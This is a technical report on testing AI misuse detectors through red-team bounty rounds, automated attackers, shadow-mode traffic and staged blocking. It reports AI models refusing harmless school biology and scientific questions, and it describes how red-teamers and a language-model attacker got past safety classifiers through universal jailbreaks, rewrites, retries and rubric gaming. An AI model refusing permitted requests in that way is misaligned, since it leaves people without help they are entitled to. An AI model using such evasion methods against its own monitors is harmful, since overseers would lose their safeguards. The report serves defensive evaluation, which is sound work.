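The number of queries is also an imperfect measure of effort. Cunningham and colleagues count queries only from users whom the classifiers refuse more than 5% of the time, to exclude people who use the free access for other purposes. A stricter system could push more users over that limit, which would add queries and lower the rate without making attacks harder. In the last round, red-teamers sent about 114 queries per hour, or one every 32 seconds, so scripts may have sent some of them.

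Time is a more natural measure but harder to obtain. Anthropic estimated that participants spent 1,736 hours on the last round by counting the five-minute blocks in its logs in which each person sent at least one query. For the 2025 round, Sharma and colleagues chose the block length that best matched the hours reported by 69 participants. They estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and caution that people may overstate their hours.

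The one vulnerability in the system with a probe took 30 hours to find. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this is the longest minimum discovery time of the four systems. However, the minimum tends to fall as the number of vulnerabilities rises, so a system with only one has an advantage on this measure even if all vulnerabilities are equally hard to find. If discovery times averaged 30 hours and followed an exponential distribution, the fastest of 13 would take a little over 2 hours on average.

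### What changed between the rounds

The rounds differed in their questions as well as in the systems tested. Before testing the two-stage cascade, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, and it kept the revised protocol for the system with a probe. An attack counts only if it succeeds on at least six questions, so failing on any three excludes it. In the 2025 round, more than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question and only four on the hardest, so replacing four questions could considerably raise or lower the number of vulnerabilities found.

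Anthropic also raised the maximum reward to $35,000. It multiplied the payment by 1.05 for each answer with at least 75% of the detail in an undefended model's answer, and paid less for attacks that worked on few questions. It gave red-teamers sample questions with their rubrics, including the retired questions. These changes should have helped attackers, so they probably don't explain a lower rate. But red-teamers also no longer used up credits when they queried the model, which could have lowered the rate by giving them less reason to avoid wasting queries.

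The guarded model also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the first round to Claude Opus 4 in the next two and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the last. Comparing the first two systems, Cunningham and colleagues argue that this hardly matters, because the classifiers determine most of a system's robustness. They rely on a test in which Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of red-team prompts against several configurations. About 16% of the attacks succeeded against a model without safety training and 14% against one with it. An input classifier reduced the success rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%.

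That argument works less well for a probe, because a change of model also means a change of detector.

The fairest comparison for the probe is with the two-stage cascade, because both systems faced the revised protocol. Red-teamers found 1 vulnerability in 198,000 queries to the system with the probe and 5 in 569,000 queries to the cascade. If the systems were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favourable to the probe would occur about half the time, so the rounds provide no evidence that adding the probe made the system more robust. They also don't rule out that it made the system less robust, because the 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates includes a rate five times as high for the system with the probe. But that system needs only about an eighth of the cascade's computation, so even equal robustness would be a good result.

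For a cleaner comparison, a developer could test the old and new systems in the same round. The developer would randomly assign red-teamers to one system or the other, give both groups the same questions and rewards, and not tell them which system they had. This is standard practice in experiments. This design costs more because the developer has to keep the old system running.

### Faults in the test itself

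A round also tests the grading and the software around the detector. In the 2025 round, one report initially looked like a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to an implementation error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. They didn't count the report against the classifiers, which is reasonable when comparing classifiers. But a real attacker could have used the error, so a developer deciding whether to launch should count it as a failure of the system.

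Sharma and colleagues found that the highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the grading rubric instead of defeating the safeguards. Their answers contained many of the expected items but would have been much less useful to someone trying to build a weapon. The grader can also miss a dangerous answer that uses unexpected terms. A developer can have experts read every answer near or above the pass mark, along with a random sample of the rest. The four rounds produced only 21 high-risk vulnerabilities, so reading the first group is a small job.

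Cunningham and colleagues found that giving red-teamers sample rubrics improved their submissions and made grading more efficient. But sharing rubrics in advance also makes it harder to keep the test fair, because people who know how the grader works can tailor their submissions to it. Using different questions for practice and for the test, and keeping the test rubrics secret, reduces this risk.

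### Holding out people

Red-teaming also produced the exchanges, about 7,000 in all, on which Cunningham and colleagues compared probes with other classifiers. None came from people whose work was used in training, so each person is in effect a separate source, and the test uses only sources left out of training.

A red-teamer often tries many versions of the same idea, and a random split would put some in the training data and others in the test. Keeping each person's attempts on one side of the split prevents this, but people on opposite sides may still use the same published trick or attack the same questions.

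Sharma and colleagues held out jailbreak methods, testing their classifiers on 5,681 attempts that used methods absent from the training data. The model refused over 95% of them with the classifiers and 14% without. But all the attempts concerned the same ten questions about chemical weapons. The strictest test would hold out people, methods and questions together, although few developers are likely to have enough attacks for that.

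Stored attacks, like public jailbreak datasets, were written to attack a different system from the one being tested. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this for their improved classifiers, which stopped more of the 2025 attacks than the system used in that round did. Comparing a new probe with the classifier that the red-teamers faced could therefore make the probe look better than it is.

Once the developer uses the attacks from a live red-team round to repair a probe, those attacks no longer show how the probe would do against new attackers. The same is true of any test set used for repairs. A probe trained on the successful attacks will probably catch them the next time, but that shows only that the repair worked on those attacks. They are still worth running on every new version, since a later change might undo the repair.

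Anthropic, for example, found weaknesses in its first system, which used separate classifiers, and designed its second, the exchange classifier, to remove them. Replaying the old attacks would have tested only whether those weaknesses were fixed, so Cunningham and colleagues let red-teamers attack the exchange classifier afresh.

A developer that wants to use red-teaming both to fix its detector and to test it fairly could follow these steps. They are inferred from the usual rules for held-out data, not taken from a published protocol.

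1. Keep the probe, the threshold and the surrounding software unchanged during the round.
2. Before it starts, randomly divide the red-teamers into a repair group and a test group, and keep people who work together in the same group.
3. Use only the repair group's attacks to retrain the probe or adjust the threshold.
4. Score the test group's attacks once with the repaired system. Treat the result as optimistic, because those attackers faced the old version.
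5. Run a new round on the repaired system, with new questions and at least some new people.

If the fifth step leads to more repairs, the developer needs to run another round after making them. The section on moving to blocking covers when the developer can stop.

### Google DeepMind's automated round

Kramár and colleagues used a language model as the attacker. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote short cyberattack requests to make them harder to detect. Rewriting can accidentally turn a harmful request into a harmless one, and a probe would then be right to let it through. An attack therefore counts as a success only if it meets two conditions:

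- the detector doesn't flag the prompt;
- a second language model judges the answer to be at least as harmful as a baseline answer.

The baseline is the answer that a version of Gemini without safety training gives to the original request. This standard is stricter for a single answer than Anthropic's, which requires half the detail of an undefended model's answer, but an attack has to work on only one request instead of six out of eight.

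The finished test set has 431 prompts, less than half the 918 short attacks in the ordinary test set, probably because the second language model rejected many rewrites. The selected probe missed 183 of the 431 prompts (42.46%, with a 95% interval of roughly 38% to 47%), compared with 8.58% of short attacks that had not been rewritten. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the same requests, missed 20.65%.

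The team calls this adaptive red teaming, but the attacker does not adapt in the final version. In the original design, it had up to ten turns per request and learned after each one whether the prompt had got past the detector and whether the answer was harmful. Kramár and colleagues ran this on 100 requests, 20 times each, and compared it with simply repeating the first turn. If M of N first turns succeed, the estimated chance of at least one success in T independent tries is

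1 − (1 − M/N)ᵀ.

If 20% of first turns succeed on a request, ten independent tries have an 89% chance of at least one success. Across the 100 requests, repetition worked better than feedback, so the team dropped the feedback. It then used AlphaEvolve, which also ran its automated search for probe designs, to improve the attacker's instructions. This raised the single-turn success rate from 20% to 26%. Showing the attacker successes and failures from other runs made feedback slightly better than repetition, but not by enough to justify the extra resources.

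The 42.46% miss rate comes from a fixed list of prompts that no attacker had tailored to the selected probe. An attacker who kept trying against that probe would probably evade it more often. One advantage of a fixed list over Anthropic's rounds is that every detector faces the same prompts.

Automated attackers can exploit bad scoring rules too. In early runs, AlphaEvolve produced prompts that crashed the servers, and the scoring rule counted a missing answer as a success. The team changed the rule to count missing answers as failures.

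### Adaptive attackers

A more basic objection to red-team rounds is that a determined attacker will get past any fixed defence, so a good result only means the round ended too soon. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. They cite *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025), which found that attackers who know how a defence works can bypass most existing defences. Experts outside the bounty program also found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's two-stage cascade, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, the UK's AI Security Institute found a way past every system it tested.

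The usual reply is that a breakable defence can still be useful if it makes attacks slow and expensive. The same article reports that the AI Security Institute's red-teamers have needed longer to find a universal jailbreak. In an example safety case, the institute describes how a developer can use red-teaming to estimate the effort needed to evade its safeguards, then enter that estimate into a model of how far the safeguards would discourage real misuse.

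Sharma and colleagues give a simple model in which an attacker needs help with a sequence of steps. Based on their most successful red-teamer, they assume that the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets only partial information. For ten steps, the chance of getting a detailed answer every time would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They present the model as an illustration, and its main weakness is the assumption that the steps are independent. An attacker with a universal jailbreak who succeeds at one step will probably succeed at the others. An attacker who fails can also try again, and the repetition experiment at Google DeepMind suggests that this is effective.

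Retrying is riskier for an attacker if the developer tracks flags by account. If a probe misses 42.46% of attempts and its errors are independent, the chance that five attempts all go unnoticed is about 1.4%. In practice, variations of one attack will often fool the probe together, and an attacker can open new accounts. Still, a test of single prompts leaves out this risk. Sharing, on the other hand, makes attacks easier. One person may spend 30 hours finding a jailbreak, but anyone who gets a copy can use it in minutes, until the developer notices and repairs the weakness.

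The objection is therefore right that red-teaming can't prove a detector unbeatable, and a developer shouldn't claim that it is after a round in which nobody beats it. The reply holds for a narrower claim, that attackers with certain skills, tools and rewards needed a certain amount of effort, though one discovery after 30 hours is weak evidence even for that. Red-teamers also have both advantages and disadvantages compared with real attackers. In 2025, Anthropic told red-teamers how the system was built and which answers had passed, and let them resubmit once, which is more help than a real attacker would get. But they earned their reward once an answer had half the detail an undefended model would give, so they had little reason to look for anything better, and a real attacker may have more time and money.

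Public guidance addresses this gap, mostly in general terms. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* gives developers a step-by-step plan made up of five principles. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a 2025 draft from the US standards agency, proposes voluntary practices. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, notes that the US guidance recommends using independent experts for red-teaming and suggests ways to compensate for the differences between red-teamers and real attackers. Anthropic has also used outside testers, and Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK institute, its US counterpart and the research organisation FAR.AI for red-teaming various versions of their system.

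Attackers will keep finding new methods after the last round, so developers also need a way to hear about them. The AI Security Institute and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre support public programs for reporting ways around safeguards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They warn that sorting and managing the reports can take a lot of work, and that a developer needs good basic security before starting such a program.

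## What can be learned from scoring live traffic without acting on the scores?

A red-team round tests a detector on people who are trying to beat it, but almost all users of a real service have other aims. To find out how the detector scores their requests, a developer can run it in shadow mode, recording the scores for live requests without acting on them, so users get the same answers as they would without the new detector.

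A shadow run scores so much traffic that it measures the flag rate very precisely. Estimating precision, the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful, takes more work because someone has to read flagged exchanges and judge them. The miss rate, the share of harmful exchanges that the detector doesn't flag, is much harder to estimate.

### Running the detector silently

1. Fix the probe, the threshold and the length of the run in advance.
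2. Connect the probe to the live model with its power to block switched off. Leave the existing safeguards on.
3. For each exchange, log the highest score, the point in the answer where the score first crossed the threshold, the product and the probe's version.
4. Every day, compare the number of exchanges scored with the number served.
5. Recompute a few hundred scores offline and check that they match the live ones.
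6. Draw a sample of flagged and unflagged exchanges, and have reviewers label them without seeing the scores.
7. Calculate the results for all traffic, then for each product and kind of request.

Cunningham and colleagues describe their own shadow run in a single paragraph, so most of these details are engineering inference.

Comparing the total number of exchanges with the number scored can reveal gaps in coverage. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an 11-month gap in Anthropic's use of its biological weapons classifiers. A flag rate can't reveal such a gap, because it covers only scored exchanges. Recomputing scores catches faults in the software around the probe, and Cunningham and colleagues recommend testing the system end to end.

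Some faults show up almost at once. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor for an AI agent that included a rule meant to catch fabricated text by its repeated sentences. On its first run in shadow mode, the rule flagged a star-rating field that about ten content sources legitimately repeat, and it would have done so every day. The developers fixed the rule the same day, and the monitor flagged nothing over the next 26 days. By the exact version of the rule of three, that result is still compatible with a false alarm on up to 11% of days. Because the monitor flagged nothing, the run also provides no evidence that it would catch a real fabrication in live use.

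Engineers also use shadow mode for other controls. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a company gateway to language models where operators test new usage limits on real traffic before enforcing them. *SECUREVENT* (2026) recommends that operators start security monitoring the same way and compare the alerts with incident tickets.

Shadow mode also helps test a detector meant to stop answers midway. Because the model finishes its answer, a reviewer can see what the user would have lost and whether the flag came early enough to matter. But if an older detector is still blocking, it will cut off some answers before the new probe can score them in full. The developer should mark those exchanges and count them separately.

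### Anthropic's month of live traffic

Anthropic ran its cascade with a probe in shadow mode on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so the second classifier cleared about 99% of what the probe sent it. The number of harmful exchanges among those cleared is unknown.

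Cunningham and colleagues also give production figures for their three earlier systems.

| System | Target rate on WildChat | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 0.1% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 0.1% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.1% for the second stage alone | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | not stated | 0.050% |

The first two systems refused less live traffic than the WildChat setting would suggest, by about a quarter and by more than half. So a threshold set on public conversations led to fewer refusals for ordinary users than expected here, but nobody could have predicted the size of the difference from WildChat alone.

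According to the paper's main text, the 0.05% comes from the month of shadow traffic, but according to a caption in the appendix, the refusal rates come from the first week after each system's deployment. The difference matters because users who are refused may rephrase the request and trigger another refusal, or may give up and leave, and neither happens in shadow mode. The cascade with a probe flagged nearly 40% more traffic than the cascade without one, but the systems guarded different models at different times, so the increase could reflect a change in what people were asking.

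The paper also compares its 0.05% with 0.38% for the 2025 system, which Anthropic calls an 87% drop. But the 0.05% is a flag rate, while the 0.38% is the increase in refusals that Sharma and colleagues found when they compared 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations with and without the classifiers. That increase was about 19 conversations and, according to Anthropic's announcement of that work, was not statistically significant. Adding a classifier can hardly make a model refuse less, so there probably was an increase, but the sample was too small to measure it well. At a rate of 0.05%, a sample of 5,000 would contain two or three flags on average.

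That 2025 system also covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to the wider set of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%. The drop from that rate would be 97%. The new system very probably refuses less, but neither percentage drop comes from a like-for-like comparison.

### Why a flag rate is not a false positive rate

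The flag rate includes both correct and wrong flags, so very different services can have the same rate. For example, three hypothetical services could each have a flag rate of 0.05% and a detector that catches 80% of harmful exchanges.

| Share of exchanges that are harmful | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.049% | 1.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.042% | 16% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.010% | 80% |

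Nearly every flag is a mistake on the first service, while four out of five are correct on the last. Nobody could tell the services apart by their flag rates. When misuse is rare, the flag rate gives only an upper bound on the false positive rate.

Anthropic's summary of the work gives 0.05% as the refusal rate "on harmless queries", which would make it a false positive rate, but the paper defines the figure as the proportion of queries refused. The figure can be used as an upper limit on wrong refusals, but not to work out how many of the flags were right.

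Kramár and colleagues make a related simplification in their tests on stored traffic. They count all sampled user requests as harmless, so correctly flagging an attack among them would count as a false positive. When attacks are rare, this barely changes the false positive rate, but it could greatly change precision.

### Labelling the flagged exchanges

To measure precision, reviewers read flagged exchanges and decide which are harmful. If there are too many to read, they can read a random sample. If they label 100 flagged exchanges and find 20 harmful, the estimated precision is 20%, with a 95% interval from about 13% to 29%. That interval is wide, but it rules out a precision of 2% or 60%.

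Reviewers who know that the probe flagged every exchange they see may label too many harmful, or tire of false alarms and label too many harmless. Mixing in unflagged exchanges and hiding the scores reduces both problems. Some cases will stay unclear, as 28 did for Snowflake's reviewers. The developer can calculate precision twice, counting the unclear cases first as harmless and then as harmful. For Snowflake, this gives 3.4% and 8.0%.

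It also helps to count users as well as exchanges. One person testing the limits of the service can produce fifty flags in an afternoon, which would make the detector look much more precise than it is for most users.

### Why misses are hard to count

In a hypothetical run of 1 million exchanges, the probe flags 500, and reviewers find that 100 of those are harmful, so precision is 20%. To look for misses, the reviewers read a random sample of 3,000 of the 999,500 unflagged exchanges and find none that are harmful.

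This result is compatible with no misses at all, but also with a great many. By the rule of three, up to about 0.1% of the unflagged exchanges could be harmful, which is roughly 1,000. For this run,

recall = 100 / (100 + number missed).

The probe catches 100% of harmful exchanges if it missed none, but only about 9% if it missed 1,000. After 3,000 readings, the developer still can't rule out either figure.

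Reading more exchanges improves the estimate of recall only slowly. To show that recall is at least 50%, the reviewers would have to rule out more than 100 misses, which means reading about 30,000 unflagged exchanges and finding none harmful. At five minutes each, that would take 2,500 hours. If the probe had missed 100, the sample would contain about three of them, and the reviewers could not rule out a higher number.

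### Sampling where misses are likely

A missed attack is more likely to have a score just below the threshold than one close to zero. So reviewers can read a larger share of the exchanges with high scores, as long as the calculation corrects for it. If pᵢ is the probability that exchange i enters the sample, and yᵢ is 1 if it turns out to be harmful and 0 if not, the estimated number of harmful exchanges is

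H = Σᵢ yᵢ / pᵢ,

where the sum runs over the sample. A harmful exchange with a 1 in 10 chance of selection counts as 10 when it is selected and as nothing when it isn't. On average it counts exactly once, which is why the estimate is unbiased.

Here is the same invented run, with the 3,000 readings divided into three bands.

| Score | Unflagged exchanges | Labelled | Each one counts as | Harmful found | Estimated harmful |
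|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 9,500 | 950 | 10 | 6 | 60 |
| Middle | 90,000 | 900 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 900,000 | 1,150 | 783 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate is now 60 misses, which gives a recall of 100 / 160, or about 63%. A simple random sample of 3,000 would have had only about a one-in-six chance of including any of those 60. The six harmful exchanges are also worth reading as examples of what the probe misses.

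However, the estimate for the low band becomes less certain. The reviewers read only 1,150 of its 900,000 exchanges, so it could still contain more than 2,300 harmful ones, whereas the plain sample limited the total to about 1,000. Finding a single harmful exchange in the low band would have added 783 to the estimate and cut recall from 63% to about 11%. Weighted sampling improves the estimate when misses cluster near the threshold, but makes it very unstable when they don't. The second case is a risk, because the attacks that Biswas's three prompt injection detectors missed had scores close to zero.

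Pinterest uses this kind of sampling every day to measure how often its users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which is more likely to pick posts with more views or higher risk scores from existing safety models. A small constant added to each score gives even the lowest-scoring posts some chance of selection. In three policy areas, the share of violations was 6 to 11 times as high in these samples as in samples weighted by views alone.

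In simulations by Dobi and colleagues, making the weights proportional to the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Using the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with proportional weights, because a few unlikely selections dominated the result. A less accurate risk score widened the interval by up to 63% but left the estimate nearly unbiased. The simulated violations made up 0.5% of posts, far more than the share of misuse that developers assume, so a probe's developer should expect less precision from the same number of labels.

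A developer can also choose exchanges for review by their scores on a different detector. Attacks that fool the probe get low probe scores, but another classifier may score them higher. In Anthropic's red-team data, the probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. This result suggests that a developer could sensibly run the external classifier on a random sample of the traffic the probe passed, then send reviewers the highest-scoring exchanges and a smaller share of the rest.

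### Correcting for labelling errors

So far the labels have been treated as correct, but reviewers make mistakes, and so do language models that label in their place. If the error rates of the labeller are known, the developer can correct for them. Let θ be the true share of harmful exchanges in a group, a the share of harmless exchanges that the labeller wrongly calls harmful, and b the share of harmful ones that it misses. The labeller will then call a share

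p = (1 − b)θ + a(1 − θ)

harmful. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p − a) / (1 − a − b).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models used as labellers. The values of a and b come from a separate set of exchanges with trusted labels.

Suppose a labeller calls 100 of the 500 flagged exchanges harmful, and is known to mislabel 5% of harmless exchanges (a) and 10% of harmful ones (b). The corrected share is (0.20 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 17.6%. About 88 of the flagged exchanges were therefore harmful, so the correction makes little difference.

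Correcting for classifier errors also changed little in *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a survey of security flaws in add-ons for AI agents. The classifier reported flaws in 26.1% of add-ons, and the corrected figure was 26.5%. It had wrongly flagged 5.8% of harmless add-ons and missed 17.5% of vulnerable ones, and the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. But if the same classifier had reported flaws in 6% of add-ons, the corrected figure would be well under 1%, because wrongly flagged add-ons would account for almost all of the reports.

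Unflagged traffic is in this second situation, since hardly any of it is harmful. Dobi and colleagues calculate that when 0.1% of items are violations, a labeller with a false positive rate of 0.1% produces about as many false positives as true ones. With a = 5%, a labeller would call about 150 of 3,000 harmless exchanges harmful. Chance could make that 140 or 160, so the correction can't detect one or two real misses. If the labeller calls fewer exchanges harmful than its error rate predicts, the formula gives a negative number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar, sets such results to zero. The cutoff was GPT-5.4's measured error rate of 3.2%, but this was based on 3 errors in 94 pairs, so the true rate could have been anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%.

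For unflagged exchanges, it is practical to have people check every one that the model labels as harmful. If they remove all the false positives, a becomes zero and the formula reduces to θ = p / (1 − b). This takes little work when the model labels few exchanges as harmful. Similarly, when Pinterest's figures jump, it sends the posts with the most influence on the result to experts before accepting the change.

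The correction also fails when the labeller is weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that a small denominator makes the result unstable. Any error in p is divided by 1 − a − b, so the error grows nearly sevenfold if the labeller catches 20% of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that caught only about a fifth of the faults in a company's AI agents. With such a labeller, a reported rate of 10% could mean a true rate from 29% to 56%. The model in that study reported no faults on one set of conversations, which gives almost no information about how many there were.

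A developer should also measure a and b separately for flagged and unflagged exchanges. The harmless exchanges that the probe flags tend to look harmful, so a labeller will probably make more mistakes on them. Dobi and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating their labeller's errors on a subsample drawn in the same way as the main sample. The error rates must also use the same unit as the count they correct, so a rate measured on whole conversations can't correct a count of single exchanges.

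### How a low average can hide a burden on one group

Most flags on live traffic can come from one profession, as in the earlier example of the security engineers. If biologists at work account for 20,000 of the million exchanges in the invented run and 300 of the 500 flags, their flag rate is 1.5%, compared with 0.02% for everyone else. With blocking on, a biologist who sends 40 requests a day would be refused about three times in a working week.

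Anthropic has reason to look for this pattern because, in tests, its probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. Sharma and colleagues had already found that false positives rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic. The published 0.05% is not broken down by field, so it is unclear how much of this excess remained after the second classifier made the final decision.

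Fable 5's biology safeguards are an example of such a burden on users. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) collects complaints about flagged questions on school biology, including one about mitochondria. According to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic later cut biology blocks by about 85%. Complaints come only after blocking has begun, and they don't show how often questions are flagged. Breaking down shadow-mode flags by topic would give the flag rate for each topic before any requests were blocked.

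The developer can break down one sample in many ways if the log records the product, language and topic of each exchange. Dobi and colleagues designed Pinterest's system this way. Estimates for small groups are still imprecise. A group with 20,000 exchanges and a flag rate of 0.05% produces only 10 flags, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.02% to 0.09%. If the developer looks at a hundred groups, a few will have high rates by chance, so the developer should take a second sample from any group with a high rate before retraining the probe.

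### Privacy limits

Labelling scored traffic requires people or another model to read private conversations, so restrictions on access to those conversations limit what a shadow run can measure. A developer that is allowed to keep scores but not text can measure the flag rate but not the precision. If reviewers can read consumer chats but not those of business customers, the precision they measure applies only to consumer chats.

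Developers already restrict how they use data from users. Kramár and colleagues removed personal information from the user traffic in their datasets. Sharma and colleagues measured refusals on real conversations but did not train on them, and got their harmless training examples from contractors. Pinterest's labellers see content and its metadata but not users' identities, and the company keeps samples in tables with restricted access and time limits.

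The following precautions are inferences from how probes work, not published practice. The probe should score the original text before the developer removes names, because any change to the text changes the activations. The developer can store scores for all traffic but text only for sampled exchanges, and delete the text once reviewers have labelled it. The developer should protect activations as carefully as the text, because they contain information about it.

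### Silent trials in medicine

Hospitals test prediction models in much the same way. In a silent trial, the model makes predictions for current patients, but their doctors don't see the predictions. *The silent trial* describes one such trial, of a model that predicts whether an infant's swollen kidney is due to an obstruction. The model had an AUC of 0.90 in development and 0.50 in the silent trial, which is no better than guessing. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the balance of left and right kidneys, and the format of the images had all changed. After they corrected for these changes, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent data.

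A fault like the change of image format could also affect a probe, for example if a product adds a system prompt that was absent from the training data. But the comparison is limited because a hospital usually finds out later whether a patient had the disease, so it can count the cases that the model missed. A developer rarely learns what a user did with an answer and has to rely on reviewers' judgement.

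Medicine has not settled on a standard method either. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review, finds that silent trials vary widely and cites another 2026 review that found no formal guidance for them. In one project, described in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, radiologists in Britain's National Health Service could not see the system's output. The team later reviewed anonymised results and used them to choose settings and prepare a formal safety case. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* places silent evaluation before any clinical use, with ethics review and checks for bias across patient groups.

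Withholding a prediction raises an ethical problem when sharing it could help someone. *Transforming sepsis management* notes that informed consent is more complicated if a model detects a dangerous infection and nobody tells the doctor. A similar problem arises with a misuse detector when a reviewer opens a flagged exchange and finds a serious attempt to build a weapon. The developer should decide before the run what reviewers will do in such cases. It should also record each intervention, because banning an account removes its later requests from the traffic being measured.

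### Reactions and rare harms

Attackers who get an answer have no reason to change their approach, so the attacks in a shadow run may have got past the older safeguards but never had to get past the new probe. Once the probe starts blocking, some attackers will rephrase their requests and others will go elsewhere. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes a user who asked for help with a grant application for research on making a virus more transmissible. When Claude refused, the user turned to VPNs, which disguise where a connection comes from, to reach less restricted models. The miss rate measured in shadow mode is therefore likely to be lower than the miss rate after launch.

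Harmless users also react to being blocked, so the number of flags in shadow mode isn't the number of refusals to expect. A long conversation about toxicology might trigger ten flags in shadow mode, but with blocking on, the user might leave after the first. Counting conversations with at least one flag gives a better idea of how many people would be refused. Scoring alone doesn't show what they would do next or whether blocking prevents any harm, since both are effects of acting on the scores. *AI as an intervention* makes the same distinction in medicine, where silent trials show how a model behaves on new patients and randomised trials test whether using it improves their health.

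The length of the run also limits what can be learned. A kind of attack that occurs once a year on average has about an 8% chance of occurring in any given month. Ordinary traffic changes too, and a run in December includes the holidays, when fewer people may be asking about laboratory work. A longer run would cover more, but it would also delay the probe's protection.

Some attacks are too rare to wait for, so a developer can send known harmful requests through the live service from test accounts. This checks whether the deployed probe still catches what it caught in the laboratory when it runs with real system prompts and products. The developer has to mark the test traffic so that it doesn't count towards the flag rate, and the test covers only attacks the developer already knows about.

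## How is blocking introduced in stages?

A shadow run shows the developer how often the detector would flag live traffic, without the flags affecting anyone. The developer could then turn on refusals for everybody at once, or give the flags more effect in steps and watch what changes. The table shows a gradual route. Some of these steps appear in published deployments, but the full sequence and the reasons for returning to an earlier step are engineering inference.

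| Step | What the developer can newly observe | When to go back a step |
|---|---|---|
| Logging only | Scores and flags on real requests | Live scores differ from laboratory scores |
| Escalation to a second classifier | How often the two stages disagree, and the added cost and delay | Escalations exceed capacity, or answers become noticeably slower |
| Human review | Whether people agree with the flags, and patterns across an account | The backlog grows, or reviewers clear nearly every case |
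| Blocking for a few accounts or one product | Complaints, retries, and users who leave | Wrong refusals pile up in one group of users |
| General blocking | How attackers respond when no unblocked account or product is left | The flag rate jumps after a change to the model or software |

Going back to logging alone makes sense when the detector refuses too many harmless requests. It is the wrong response to a missed attack, because logging wouldn't have stopped that attack either and would let through the attacks that the detector does catch. After a miss, the developer can lower the threshold, repair the probe or restrict access to the model. Each product and each category of misuse needs its own switch for blocking, so that wrong refusals in biology don't force the developer to stop blocking requests for help with cyberattacks.

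### Escalation to a second classifier

The cascade is the best-documented step between logging and refusal. The system that Cunningham and colleagues built for Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as follows.

1. The probe scores every exchange while the model writes its answer.
2. If the score passes a first threshold, the system sends the exchange to an external classifier, which Anthropic fine-tuned from its small Claude Haiku 4.5 model.
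3. The system combines the two scores, both taken before the sigmoid: z = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.
4. If z passes a second threshold, the system refuses.

The external classifier therefore can't simply overrule the probe. Suppose the second threshold is 2, an invented value. The classifier score needed for a refusal is then (2 − 0.55 × probe score) / 0.45:

| Probe score | Classifier score needed for a refusal |
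|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 0.8 |
| 5 | −1.7 |

The classifier's second opinion gives less protection to harmless users whose requests score high on the probe. With a probe score of 5, a request is refused even if its classifier score is −1, which corresponds to only a 27% probability of harm. This matters for scientists because Anthropic's probe flagged their harmless requests more often than the external classifiers did.

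The weights also depend on the scale of the scores. If a retrained probe produced scores twice as large, it would have twice the influence at the same weight of 0.55, so the developer should recheck the weights whenever either part changes.

More false positives are acceptable when a detector escalates than when it refuses, because a mistaken escalation only uses some extra computation. Cunningham and colleagues report computation relative to their version of the older system, which had separate classifiers for requests and answers. A single exchange classifier used 150% as much computation as that system, the two-stage cascade without a probe used 27.8%, and the cascade with a probe used 3.5%.

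In the cascade without a probe, the second stage handled about 10% of traffic and used about 23% of the computation, or 6.4 of the 27.8 points. The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic. At that rate, the same second stage would use about 3.5 points, which matches the published total for the system with the probe. The probe itself therefore uses almost no computation, and the total depends on how much traffic it escalates. If it escalated twice as much, the system would still use only about a quarter of the computation of the cascade without a probe.

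The 3.5% is a share of the computation used by the older safeguards, not by Claude. The original 2025 system added about 23% to the computation needed to run the model. If the older system in this comparison added about as much, the new one adds roughly 0.8%.

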